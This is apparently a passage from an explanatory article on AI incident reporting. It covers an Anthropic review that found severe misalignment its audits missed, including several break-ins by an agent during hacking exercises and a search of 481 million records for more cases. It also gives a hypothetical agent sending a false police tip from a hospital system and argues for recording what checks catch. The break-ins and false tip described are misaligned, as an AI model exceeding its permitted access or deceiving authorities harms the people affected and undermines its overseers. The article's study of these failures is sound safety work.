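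The September assessment also says that Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added such a test. An extra week of pre-release testing might not have found the problem, because the testers would first have had to think of that unusual combination.

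### Failures that nobody reports

Each of the four accounts depends largely on what the organisation involved chose to investigate and publish. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of records that also involved internet access. The company found the case in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no further cases as severe.

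Developers can freely search the logs of their own tests, but not the logs of every customer. This partly explains why a large share of the reported incidents come from evaluations. If an agent sent a false tip to the police from a hospital's private system, the incident might never be reported publicly.

The most serious gap in incident reports is that they don't record the failures that earlier work prevented. Suppose a company's systems contain 1,000 dangers. Designers remove 900, testers catch 60 of the remaining 100, and 40 cause incidents. Investigators decide that better design could have stopped 30 of the 40 and better testing 20, with 10 in both groups. Design gets the blame for three quarters of the incidents, although it removed 90% of the dangers and testing caught only 60% of those that reached it. Neither removal rate measures the marginal return, which depends on how many of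 the last 40 dangers another week of design or testing would have caught.

A company could fill part of this gap by recording what each check catches as well as what gets past it. For the coding agent, this would mean noting when a design review removes access to stored passwords, when a test finds an unsafe deletion, and when a monitor stops one. Keeping these records need not take long, since the Lucent analysts spent an average of 19 minutes on each defect, even though the defects were about a year old. But when a later Lucent project asked all its engineers to classify defects as they fixed them, about 30% of the entries were inconsistent, probably because the form was too complicated for people who used it only occasionally.
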